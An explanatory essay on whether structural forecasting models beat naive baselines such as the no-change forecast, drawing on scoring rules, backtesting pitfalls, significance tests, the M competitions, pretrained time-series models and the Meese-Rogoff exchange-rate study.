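# Structural models and naive baselines: what forecasting track records show, and what they imply for forecasting AI

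## What is being compared and how a winner is decided

Forecasting means estimating a future quantity, or the probability of a future event, from current information. One approach is to build a structural model, a set of equations representing the causes of the outcome. Weather services do this when they compute tomorrow's winds from the laws of fluid motion, and central banks do it when they derive inflation from wages, spending and interest rates. The alternative is a rule that leaves out causes, such as "next year will be like this year". Forecasters call such a rule a naive baseline and use it mainly as a standard, because a model that forecasts no better than the rule does not justify its added complexity.

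Structural models contain more knowledge than naive baselines but do not always forecast better, and their record varies a good deal between fields. Physics-based weather forecasts comfortably beat simple rules a few days ahead, while economists have struggled for decades to improve on a forecast of "no change" for exchange rates. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice between methods. They can extend the trend in some measure of ability, or they can model the computing power and research effort that produce it. Which method wins depends partly on decisions made before the forecasting, above all which rule serves as the baseline and how the scorer counts errors.

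### From rules without causes to models built of them

The simplest rule is the persistence forecast, also called the no-change forecast, which sets the next value equal to the last one observed. In symbols, fₜ₊₁ = yₜ, where y is the series and f the forecast. For data with a seasonal pattern, a better version repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. On *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial time series, repeating the last value gives 1.22 times the error of repeating the last season.

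Trend extrapolation adds the average past change to the latest value: fₜ₊₁ = yₜ + (mean past change). In *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, an early study of US business forecasts, Zarnowitz (1967) also tried adding only the most recent change, which gave worse results for most variables.

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases. If it has rained on 30% of June days in a city's records, the base-rate forecast for any future June day is 30%. Meteorologists call this kind of forecast climatology.

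Statistical rules fitted to the series alone are slightly more elaborate. The standard one is the autoregression, fₜ₊₁ = a + b₁yₜ + b₂yₜ₋₁ + …, which estimates from past data how much weight to give each earlier value. Zarnowitz still counted it as naive, because it is "innocent of economic theory proper". By that reasoning, a neural network trained only on a series' own past is also naive, even if it has thousands of parameters, because it includes no theory of what causes the series to change.

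Forecasting models differ in how much causal structure they include. A simple Phillips curve, the textbook relation between unemployment and inflation, forecasts inflation from its current rate and the gap between unemployment and its recent average. It is an autoregression plus one causal idea, that a tight labour market pushes prices up. In the most structural models, nearly every equation represents a mechanism, as in a physical simulation of the atmosphere.

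Market odds, the fifth baseline, are the probabilities implied by prices on a betting or prediction market, after removing the operator's margin. They are hard to place on this scale because reading a price takes no theory, but the traders who set it may have used any model. This "naive" baseline can therefore reflect more causal knowledge than the model being tested. A poll measures present opinion, so using it to forecast an election result is a persistence forecast about voters. Expert judgement can fall anywhere on the scale because it mixes causal beliefs with extrapolation in unrecorded proportions. Zarnowitz thought most professional forecasts relied partly on extrapolation, and didn't always use it well.

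### Keeping score

Forecasts of a quantity are usually scored by mean squared error, MSE = (1/n) Σ (yₜ − fₜ)². Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), has the units of the thing being forecast. Squaring makes one miss of 10 count as much as a hundred misses of 1, which is a judgement about how much errors of different sizes matter. Elliott and Timmermann (2016), in *Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, complain that in the vast majority of empirical studies, researchers use squared error without asking whether it suits the decision at hand.

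An error of 1.9 percentage points tells a reader little until something stands beside it. Theil's U, named after the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil, supplies the comparison:

U = RMSE of the model / RMSE of the no-change forecast

A value below 1 means that the model did better than no change. The skill score gives the share of a baseline's error that the model removes:

skill = 1 − (model's score / baseline's score)

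A skill score of zero means the forecast is no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it is worse. With MSE as the score and no change as the baseline, skill equals 1 − U², so the same result can look different depending on which number is reported. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) forecasts US inflation twelve months ahead. Its Phillips curve had an RMSE of 1.94 percentage points, against 2.14 for no change. That improvement looks larger as a skill of 0.18 than as a U of 0.90.

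Forecasts that give the probability of an event can be scored with the Brier score or the log score. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, (1/n) Σ (pₜ − oₜ)², where pₜ is the forecast probability and oₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better on both, and forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe.

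Here are five invented days on which a model and a base rate of 30% each gave a probability of rain.

| Day | Rain? | Model | Base rate | Squared error, model | Squared error, base rate | Log score, model | Log score, base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 0.105 | 1.204 |
| 2 | no | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.357 |
| 3 | no | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.357 |
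| 4 | yes | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.960 | 0.490 | 3.912 | 1.204 |
| 5 | no | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.357 |
| Mean | | | | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.867 | 0.696 |

The model beats the baseline on the Brier score, with a skill of 1 − 0.200/0.250 = 0.20, but loses on the log score, with a skill of about −0.25. The loss is entirely due to day 4, when the model gave a 2% chance of rain and it rained. The log score penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does, and a forecast of exactly zero would have received an infinite penalty. Which score to trust depends on how much a confident mistake hurts the person using the forecast.

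Luck also affects raw scores. If the true chance of rain is 30%, even a perfect forecaster who says 30% every time will average a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI models to forecast events in simulated worlds, measures how far each Brier score exceeds that of the true probability. Outside controlled settings like this, nobody knows the true probability, so evaluators have to compare two forecasters on the same events.

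### What makes the contest fair

Most published comparisons are backtests, which work out afterwards what a model would have forecast had someone run it at the time, whereas a true forecast is recorded before the outcome. A backtest should at least be out of sample, meaning that it tests the model on data that played no part in building or fitting it, because adding parameters always improves the fit to old data but can make forecasts of new data worse. Researchers commonly fit the model on data up to some date, forecast the next value, move forward a month, refit and repeat. Even then, they usually know what happened later when they choose what to try.

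Data revisions are a subtler leak. Governments correct economic statistics after publishing them, sometimes for years, so a backtest on today's figures includes numbers that no forecaster had at the time. Orphanides and van Norden (2003), in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, studied the output gap, the distance between an economy's output and its estimated trend, which in theory signals rising or falling inflation. On final data, many versions of the gap seemed useful for predicting inflation. On the data available at each date, the advantage was "mostly illusory", and forecasts that used the gap were often less accurate than forecasts that ignored it. This was partly because the data were revised and partly because adding later years changes the estimated trend. For example, on the data available at the start of 1969, one standard method put US output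 below trend in 1967 and 1968. On the final data, the same method put 1968 output above trend. Orphanides and van Norden (2004) later softened the wording, reporting that forecasts from real-time estimates "do not perform nearly as well".

Exchange rates are a more extreme case. A well-known 1995 study found that economic models beat a forecast of no change for the German mark and the yen at long horizons. Faust, Rogers and Wright (2001), in *Exchange Rate Forecasting*, reran the test on dozens of successive editions of the same official database. The models beat the no-change forecast only with editions from one period of about two years.

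Data revisions do not hurt every model, though. In the inflation study, the accuracy of Agyekum and Obese's Phillips curve barely changed between revised data and the data available at the time, because statisticians hardly revise consumer prices and unemployment. Their regression on nine economic variables beat the no-change forecast at twelve months with revised data (an RMSE of 1.78 against 2.14) but lost narrowly with the data available at the time (2.17 against 2.14). The regression's loss of accuracy calls for caution, because the data include a revision of 15.1 percentage points to one year's GDP growth, which looks more like a change in the base year of the accounts than news about the economy.

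Both sides also need the same information and the same forecast horizon, or distance ahead. Researchers tend to favor their own model here, often without noticing. Zarnowitz first computed his naive forecasts of industrial production from third-quarter data, although forecasters writing at the end of the year already had October's figure and perhaps November's. When he gave the no-change rule the November figure, the ratio of the forecasters' error to the rule's error rose by up to half, to between 0.65 and 0.80, so the forecasters still won, but by much less.

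*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, documents the same fault in research on exchange-rate forecasting. Many studies forecast a currency's average rate over a month and compare the model with last month's average, even though the last day's rate is more recent. If the daily rate moves entirely at random, a no-change forecast from the last day has an MSE 44% lower than one from the monthly average, so a model can beat the monthly average "by construction" without any predictive power. All 19 surveyed studies of trade-weighted rates and all 18 of two-currency rates used the monthly average as the baseline. Against the stricter baseline of the last day's rate, using daily data and real-time methods, the paper still found some predictability in trade-weighted rates for up to half of countries, but much of the apparent predictability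 in two-currency rates was spurious.

### Could the gap be chance?

Until the 1990s forecasters mostly ranked methods by average error and stopped there, without standard errors. Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, proposed the test that economists now reach for first. For each period, take the loss of one forecast minus the loss of the other and call it dₜ. The loss can be a squared error, a Brier term or something else that suits the user. Then compute

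DM = (mean of d) / √(V/n)

where n is the number of forecasts and V is the variance of d, adjusted for correlation between neighbouring periods. If the two methods are equally accurate, DM behaves in large samples like a draw from the standard normal distribution, and values beyond ±1.96 turn up only 5% of the time. On the five rainy and dry days the mean difference in squared error is −0.050 in the model's favour, and DM comes to about −0.37 (ignoring any correlation between days). Nobody should conclude anything from those five days.

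Two hundred forecasts can also be too few to decide a winner. Agyekum and Obese's best method, gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, had a twelve-month RMSE of 1.30 over 204 monthly forecasts, against 1.94 for the Phillips curve. The test gave a p-value of 0.22, so a gap that large could be due to chance. Twelve-month forecasts made in neighbouring months overlap almost completely, so 204 of them amount to far fewer separate trials.

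The test itself can fail, and its failures tend to produce false winners. *ForeComp* (2026), a software package for such comparisons, documents distortions in short samples. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that as the differences become more correlated over time, the test first loses the power to detect a better forecast, then past a certain point starts declaring a winner when the forecasts are equally accurate. Heavy-tailed errors, where a few enormous misses dominate, are worse. According to *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026), they can raise a test's false alarm rate from the intended 5% to as much as 70%. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that when two forecasts differ mainly in how they handle rare events that have hardly occurred yet, the test will declare a winner almost regardless of the truth.

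Someone who compares fifty models with a baseline will probably find one that beats it by luck. The review *Forecasting* (2020) traces a family of tests for this situation, beginning with the economist Halbert White's "reality check" of 2000, which assesses whether the best model in the batch is really better than the baseline.

### How the baseline can decide the verdict

Suppose a series stands at 100 after growing by 5 a year on average, and its next five values are 105, 109, 115, 120 and 124. A model starts each year from the latest value and forecasts growth of 3. Its errors are 2, 1, 3, 2 and 1, for an MSE of 3.8. The no-change forecast misses each year's growth entirely and has an MSE of 23.6, so the model's skill against it is 0.84, which looks excellent. A baseline that assumes growth will continue at its past average forecasts a rise of 5 each year and has an MSE of 0.6. Against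 that baseline, the same model has a skill of −5.3.

Some professional forecasts have beaten a forecast of no change but lost to a simple trend. Zarnowitz compared eight sets of professional forecasts of US gross national product, the total output of the country's residents, for years between 1953 and 1963. All eight had smaller errors than a forecast of no change. One of them, set E, had an RMSE of $16.7 billion against $24.6 billion for no change, a ratio of 0.68. But a trend forecast, which added the average past increase to the latest figure, had an RMSE of only $15.3 billion. For household spending on nondurable goods such as food and clothing, which rises smoothly, another set had less than half the error of no change but 2.4 times the error of the trend.

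The trend rule won on average error, but it could not predict recessions. Its forecast changes had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual yearly changes, compared with 0.64 for set E. A firm worried about the next downturn might reasonably have kept paying for set E.

A no-change forecast is easy to beat on a growing series, but a trend forecast is not always harder to beat. Zarnowitz found that the two rules were much closer on industrial production, which fluctuated more and grew less steadily, with RMSEs of 10.6 and 9.9 index points. Sometimes the choice of baseline is between persistence and a long-run average. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) forecasts, a month ahead, how well AI language models perform on the coding test LiveCodeBench. Repeating the previous month's result gave a mean absolute error of 0.085, and averaging all earlier months gave 0.155. A method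 with an error of 0.12 would therefore beat the average but lose to persistence.

The strongest simple baseline can also change with the horizon. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests forecasts of activity in the mouse brain up to two seconds ahead. The last-value forecast kept getting worse at longer horizons, while the best neural network's error drifted towards that of the past average, and beyond about 1.5 seconds the network did no better than that average. Compared with the last value alone, the network would have appeared useful further ahead than it was. Computing several simple rules takes little effort, and the model can then be judged against whichever did best on that kind of series at that horizon.

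### A missing baseline in stock forecasting

A study of share prices shows what happens when researchers report no simple rule. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (November 2026), Sitaula and Opitz forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. They fitted five linear regressions and 24 designs of recurrent neural network, which is built for sequences, on market and economic data from 2006 onwards. They trained each network design 30 times and tested everything on 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025. These are the best results from each family, with the no-change forecast listed first.

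| Forecast | RMSE (index points) | Correlation with actual level |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 | 0.9973 |
| Recurrent network, three layers | 53.97 | 0.9972 |
| LSTM network, one layer (a recurrent network with a longer memory) | 54.06 | 0.9972 |
| Lasso regression | 54.63 | 0.9971 |

Every model in the table does worse than the naive baseline in the top row. Even the best neural network has a U of 1.015 and a skill of −0.03. Without the baseline, the models would look successful, because the neural networks beat regression and the forecasts correlate almost perfectly with actual prices. But any forecast close to yesterday's price would produce a correlation near 0.997, since an index that starts the day near 5,000 usually ends it near 5,000.

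Sitaula and Opitz found two other habits in this literature that make a missing baseline easier to overlook. Some researchers smooth the actual prices before scoring against them, which by their estimate lowers the RMSE by 10 to 20 points without improving the forecasts. Others train a network many times and report only the best run. One of the 180 single-layer recurrent runs in their study scored 52.99, just under the baseline, and would have looked like a real improvement if reported alone. They say all three practices together can turn an RMSE of about 55 into a published 34, but they don't show the run that produces that figure.

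They did not show that the networks are worse than a no-change forecast. When they averaged ten copies of each of their two best designs and ran the Diebold-Mariano test, the p-values were 0.18 and 0.25, and they concede that 966 days may be too few to settle such a small difference. The results also cover only one index, one horizon and one test period.

A stricter study from the same month reached a similar conclusion, however. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) tested five large networks, pretrained on many kinds of series, on price movements within the day for futures on two US share indices. The researchers registered their plan in advance and ran the main evaluation blind. None of the five networks beat a forecast of no change. The networks partly recovered a pattern that the researchers had planted in the data, so the method could have detected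 a real pattern if it had been strong enough.

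## Why a correct model can lose: the cost of estimating it

A model whose equations are exactly right can still forecast less accurately than a naive rule, such as predicting that a share price will stay the same. Equations contain numbers, such as how far inflation falls when unemployment rises by a percentage point, and forecasters usually have to estimate those numbers from limited data. Errors in the estimates carry over into the forecast. A slightly false rule that needs no fitting can therefore be more accurate than a true model with badly estimated numbers.

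### Noise, bias and estimation error

Suppose that an outcome y equals a true function f of what the forecaster knows, plus noise with variance σ² that nobody could foresee. The forecaster fits a function f̂ to past data and uses that instead of f. Averaged over all the samples of data that chance might have produced, the squared error of a new forecast is the sum of three parts:

expected squared error = σ² + (mean of f̂ − f)² + variance of f̂

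Here σ² is irreducible noise, which remains even for a forecaster who knows f. The middle term is squared bias, the error from leaving something out of the model or assuming something false. The variance of f̂ is estimation error, which is how much the forecast would vary from sample to sample. A no-change forecast has no estimation error because it has no fitted parameters, but it is usually biased. The true model has little or no bias, but fitting its parameters adds estimation error.

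Estimation error is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter, a constant. The best estimate of the constant is the average of n past values, which has a variance of σ²/n, so the forecast's expected squared error is σ² + σ²/n. In a linear regression with k parameters, estimation adds about kσ²/n, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Each estimated parameter therefore adds roughly σ²/n, whether or not its variable belongs in the model. Including a variable with a real but weak effect improves the forecast only if leaving it out would add more than σ²/n of squared bias. A number already known from elsewhere, such as a physical constant, adds no estimation error.

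### A false rule that wins for 19 years

Suppose a quarterly series truly follows

yₜ₊₁ = 0.95 yₜ + noise

so that each quarter it closes 5% of the gap to its long-run average of zero. The no-change forecast wrongly assumes that the gap stays open, and misses by 0.05yₜ on top of the noise. The variance of the series is σ²/(1 − 0.95²), so the false assumption adds on average

0.05² × σ²/(1 − 0.95²) = σ² × (1 − 0.95)/(1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.026σ²

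A rival forecaster knows the correct form of the equation but has to estimate its slope and constant from n observations. This adds about 2σ²/n to the expected squared forecast error. The false rule adds the same amount of error when n is 78, which is 19.5 years of quarterly data. With a shorter history, the false rule gives the better forecast.

With a slope of φ instead of 0.95, the break-even point is 2(1 + φ)/(1 − φ) observations, so it rises steeply as φ approaches 1, where the best forecast is no change.

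| True slope | Added error of no change (share of σ²) | Break-even, observations | Years of quarterly data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.111 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.053 | 38 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.026 | 78 | 19.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 398 | 99.5 |

The fitted model probably needs more data than these figures suggest. The estimation error of 2σ²/n is a large-sample approximation, and in short samples of a very persistent series the fitted slope tends to be too low, which would push the break-even point beyond 78 quarters. The forecaster in the example also knew which variable to use. One who added eight irrelevant variables would face an estimation error of 10σ²/n and need 390 quarters, or more than 97 years, to break even. Only data since the last structural break (a lasting change in how the series behaves) count toward these totals, because older data can mislead.

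Even with unlimited data, the correct model's mean squared error one quarter ahead is only 2.5% lower than that of the no-change forecast (a Theil's U of 0.987), a gap that few tests could tell from chance. Five years ahead, the no-change forecast's mean squared error is 47% above the unavoidable error. Estimation error also grows with distance, but more slowly, so the same approximation puts the break-even at about 53 quarters of data.

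### Weights that nobody estimated

When estimating weights would add too much error, a forecaster can skip estimating them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes put the predictors on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. He compared the result with regression, which picks the weights that best fit past cases. The correlations below are between predictions and outcomes, and those for regression come from cases not used to fit the weights.

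| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients | 11 test scores | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students | 10 measures | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students | 3 measures | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression predicted clearly better than equal weights for the psychiatric patients, where it had almost 80 cases per predictor, and slightly worse for the grades, where it had nine. Dawes took from other researchers' simulations the rule that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights. The faculty ratings fall near that threshold because the regression was fitted on half of the 111 students, so some of the gap of 0.10 may be due to how the sample happened to be split.

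Equal weights lose so little because the accuracy of a weighted sum barely changes near the best weights, which decision researchers call a flat maximum. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80, although Y's weight relative to X's is four times as large in the first sum as in the second. Dawes and a colleague drew the weights at random 10,000 times, keeping only the correct signs. On the graduate grades, these random models averaged a correlation of 0.51, against 0.33 and 0.37 for two groups of students who predicted the grades by judgement.

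Equal-weight models still depend on theory. Someone had to choose the variables and know in which direction each one pushed, and that knowledge is causal, or close to it. It added no estimation error because nobody estimated it from the data. Equal weights only rank cases, though, which is enough for an admissions committee, but a forecaster of inflation needs a level and has to fit at least a constant and a scale.

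### Thirteen thousand variables

The Fragile Families Challenge tested the opposite strategy of using everything. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave teams of researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected from a child's birth in a large US city around 2000 until the age of nine. For half of the families, teams also saw six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted. They had to predict those outcomes for families whose results the organizers held back. Teams had about six variables for every family they could learn from, too many for an ordinary regression, and many used machine-learning methods built for such data.

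The organizers scored 160 teams by their skill against a baseline that always predicts the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression on four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. A specialist chose the variables, which were the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education at the birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The last variable makes the benchmark partly a persistence forecast.

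Of the three parts, noise probably accounted for most of the remaining error, at least with respect to these variables. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. If each method had gone wrong in its own way, the entries would have scattered more widely. However, all the teams learned from the same 2,100 or so families, so their entries could have shared the quirks of that sample. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to look for the causes, and concluded in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that the sources of unpredictability in those families' stories may apply broadly.

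The scores are hard to compare across outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that 6% of the families used for fitting had been evicted while 23% had a parent in job training, so a skill of 0.05 means something different for each. This weakens any ranking of the six outcomes by predictability, but not the comparison with the four-variable model on the same outcome.

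### A review in favour of simplicity

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) makes the broadest claim for simple methods. It covers 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers, and in 81 of those comparisons the simple method was more accurate or about equally accurate. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, complexity raised the error by 27% on average.

Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, and they state that the number of variables is irrelevant. On this definition, an index that adds up 27 variables with equal weights is simple, and so is an average of several forecasts, while a Bayesian model with three parameters is complex. When colleagues sent in studies in which methods with more variables had done better, Green and Armstrong mostly set them aside because those studies did not test complexity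 as they defined it. The 27% is therefore not an estimate of how much error extra parameters add, and it does not confirm the σ²/n argument.

They searched online by keyword, followed up references and wrote to researchers. They call the resulting assessments crude and do not claim to be comprehensive. They also rated the methods themselves, though they published the ratings. In their defence, they repeatedly asked for evidence against their conclusion and contacted the researchers they cited. They also argue that journals prefer complex methods, so publication bias should have worked against their conclusion.

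The counting favours simple methods in other ways too. The paper counts ties as wins for the simple method and does not report them separately. Many of its percentages compare simple methods with the average of the complex ones, not with the best available. Only 23 of the 97 comparisons involve causal methods, and the 25% penalty for those rests on five estimates, which is weak evidence for any general conclusion about structural models. *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series* (Fildes and Petropoulos, 2015), in the same special issue, found that choosing a method separately for each series, the more laborious approach, worked best within groups of similar series or when the methods' relative accuracy was stable over time.

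Much of the review's evidence comes from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has run since 1982. Entrants forecast a set of time series whose later values the organizers already have or will soon collect. Green and Armstrong calculate that simple methods had 34% less error than complex ones in the first competition, 27% less in the second and about 1% less in the third, in 2000. They think the gap narrowed because entrants had learned which complex methods fail and stopped submitting them. The simple methods in the third competition included Rule-Based Forecasting, an expert system that Armstrong had helped develop.

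### What pooling changed

The fourth competition, M4, had 100,000 series, and only 50 of the 248 entrants forecast all of them, according to the International Institute of Forecasters in *The M-Competitions and their far-reaching contributions* (2018). Some M4 results supported the review. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) report in *The M4 Competition* that all six pure machine-learning entries lost to a plain average of standard statistical methods, and that only one beat a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. But the winner, a hybrid by Slawek Smyl of Uber, had an error close to 10% below that of the same average. Smyl fitted a few smoothing parameters to each series and trained a neural network on many series together.

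When many series share a pattern, a model trained on all of them can estimate the pattern's parameters from the combined data, so n in σ²/n becomes the total number of observations. This adds some bias wherever a series departs from the shared pattern, but in the M5 competition, held in 2020, the reduction in variance far outweighed it. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes 42,840 series of daily unit sales at Walmart, the US retailer, built up from 30,490 combinations of product and store. A model fitted to one combination could use at most 1,941 days of data, while a model fitted to all of them could use about 59 million data points. Most of the winning teams trained gradient-boosted trees across many products.

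The best of the organizers' 24 benchmarks was exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values in which recent ones count most. The winner's error was 22.4% lower, a larger margin than in any earlier M competition. But only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat the benchmark, and fewer than half beat a no-change forecast. Choosing among models is also a kind of estimation. During the competition, 672 teams submitted forecasts that beat the benchmark, but more than a third of them then chose a worse one as their final entry.

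As Green and Armstrong's averages would predict, the typical elaborate entry lost to a simple method. But their statement that "the need for complexity has not arisen" no longer holds where thousands of related series are available. M5 does not show how much causal information contributed, because entrants also received prices, promotions and a calendar of special events, and the paper's comparison does not separate the value of those from the value of pooling. The top 50 teams cut the benchmark's error by an average of 40% for company-wide sales, but by only about 3% for single products. Sales of a product that sells once every few days are mostly noise, and pooling cannot remove σ².

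Competition results also do not transfer automatically to other data. *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, Fildes's commentary on M4, compared M4's daily business series with a set of daily retail data. Exponential smoothing had an average error of 1.7% on the M4 series and 11.1% on the retail data, and its advantage over a seasonal no-change rule was 15% in one and 27% in the other. Fildes accepts that M4 restored some credit to complex methods, but he advises each organization to run a competition on its own series.

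### Pretrained models

The latest step is to pool data from a vast and varied collection of series. A pretrained time-series model, also called a foundation model, is a large neural network trained on such a collection. It can then forecast a new series from that series' history, with no further fitting. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion data points. Nobody could estimate that many parameters from one company's sales. The model still has to infer a pattern from the new series' history, so some estimation error remains, but training has already narrowed the range of likely patterns.

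These models now clearly outperform simple rules on public benchmarks. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that an earlier version, TimesFM-2.5, had a skill score of 29.5% (95% interval 25.5% to 34.2%) relative to repeating the last season on GIFT-Eval, a collection of 97 forecasting tasks. In a snapshot of the same benchmark, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) finds that three pretrained models outperform every statistical or purpose-trained neural method listed.

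Some of that lead may come from models having seen the test data in training. According to research cited in *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026), only about 6% of 401 datasets used to test 22 such models were absent from every model's training data, and an overlap of even 0.1% could shift the measured error by 8 to 29 percentage points. The paper therefore uses newly generated test data, 7,200 series from nine known processes, with histories of 24 to 200 values and a horizon of 12 steps. For several of the processes, an automatic search over ARIMA models, a family of extended autoregressions, could find exactly the right equation.

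Whether automatic ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 depended on how much history it had. On seasonal data generated by an ARIMA process, it was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 when it had four or more seasonal cycles. With two cycles, the automatic procedures could not fit a seasonal model and used non-seasonal ones instead, which led to the largest failures in the study. Across all conditions, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, whereas every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in some condition. Without the two-cycle cases, ARIMA's worst ratio drops to 1.62.

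This is the 78-observation example again, with a pretrained network as the rule that needs no fitting. None of the other four pretrained models in the study had this safety margin, and TimesFM-3 lost it at longer horizons. Between 25 and 48 steps ahead, it forecast a decline for a growth process that had levelled off and stayed flat. The artificial data may also have suited the network, since part of its training data was synthetic.

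On real data, the number of observations that classical methods need to match pretrained models varies widely. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, gave classical methods between 2% and 100% of the available training data on 30 datasets and compared them with somewhat older pretrained models. The classical methods never caught up on 16 datasets. On the other 14, they caught up after between 21 and 22,177 observations. Training the pretrained models further on the target series rarely helped, and on short series it raised the error by up to 52%, as one would expect, since further training reintroduces the error of estimating parameters from the series. Jerome and Simon also tried to predict whether and when classical methods would catch up from the features of a dataset. Their predictions were right 40% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer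 would have been right 53% of the time.

Adding data about causes to a pretrained model does not reliably help when data are very scarce. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2026) forecasts new students at one university from 19 annual figures. For domestic students, adding an index of the pressures on the university made the small Chronos-Bolt networks more accurate but TimesFM and an ARIMA model much less accurate. Even the improvement in Chronos-Bolt is uncertain, because language models scored the index from documents about past years, and their training data may have included how those years turned out.

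Pretraining has helped least on economic data. Ebrahim and colleagues tested models on 101 macroeconomic series, using only values published after the models' documented training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods. In Jerome and Simon's study, classical methods needed the least data to overtake the pretrained models on the US macroeconomic series, where they did so with parameters fitted on 21 months. They also needed little data to overtake the pretrained models on daily exchange rates.

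## Economic forecasts: sudden shifts and the no-change rule

Structural models had trouble forecasting economic series long before pretrained networks did. Estimation error is part of the reason, but two other causes probably matter more. Market prices already reflect most of what a modeller knows, which leaves little for a model to predict. Economies also shift suddenly. After a shift, a model that predicts a return to the old average keeps missing in the same direction, while a no-change forecast soon adjusts to the new level.

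### The exchange-rate test of 1983

When the major currencies began to float in 1973, economists explained their movements with models of money, income and interest rates. The models fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, asked whether they could also forecast, and chose three that are all versions of one equation:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅TB + a₆TB\* + u

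Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, m the logarithm of the money supply, y the logarithm of real income, r the short-term interest rate, π expected long-run inflation, TB the accumulated trade balance and u the error. An asterisk marks the foreign country. In theory a₁ equals 1, so a 1% rise in US money relative to foreign money raises the dollar price of foreign currency by 1%. The flexible-price model assumes that goods prices adjust at once and drops the last three economic terms. The sticky-price model assumes that prices adjust slowly and keeps the expected-inflation term. The most elaborate version adds the trade balances.

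Meese and Rogoff fitted each model on monthly data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast the dollar's rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then repeated this month by month up to June 1981. To forecast next year's exchange rate, each model required next year's money supplies, incomes and interest rates. Meese and Rogoff used the true later values, so bad forecasts of these inputs could not explain a model's poor results.

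In the main comparison, no model had a lower root mean squared error than the no-change forecast for any currency at any horizon. The errors below are approximate percentages for forecasts twelve months ahead. They come from a variant that used price levels instead of money supplies, because the link between money and prices had broken down in the 1970s.

| Exchange rate | No change | Flexible-price model | Sticky-price model | Sticky-price model with trade balances |
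|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Dollar against a basket of currencies | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The no-change forecast was poor, with a typical miss of 18% on the yen, but almost all the alternatives were worse, including statistical models without economic content and, for the most part, the forward rate (the price at which traders agree today to exchange currencies later). In one of the scattered exceptions, the most elaborate model, using a different measure of expected inflation, beat the no-change forecast by 2% for the currency basket at twelve months.

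Imprecise coefficients were not the main problem, although the first fits had only 45 months of data for up to seven coefficients. Meese and Rogoff tested this in a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*. They tried a grid of plausible coefficient values, drawn from theory and earlier research on money demand, and estimated only the intercept. No combination beat the no-change forecast at horizons under a year, and the improvements at longer horizons were sporadic.

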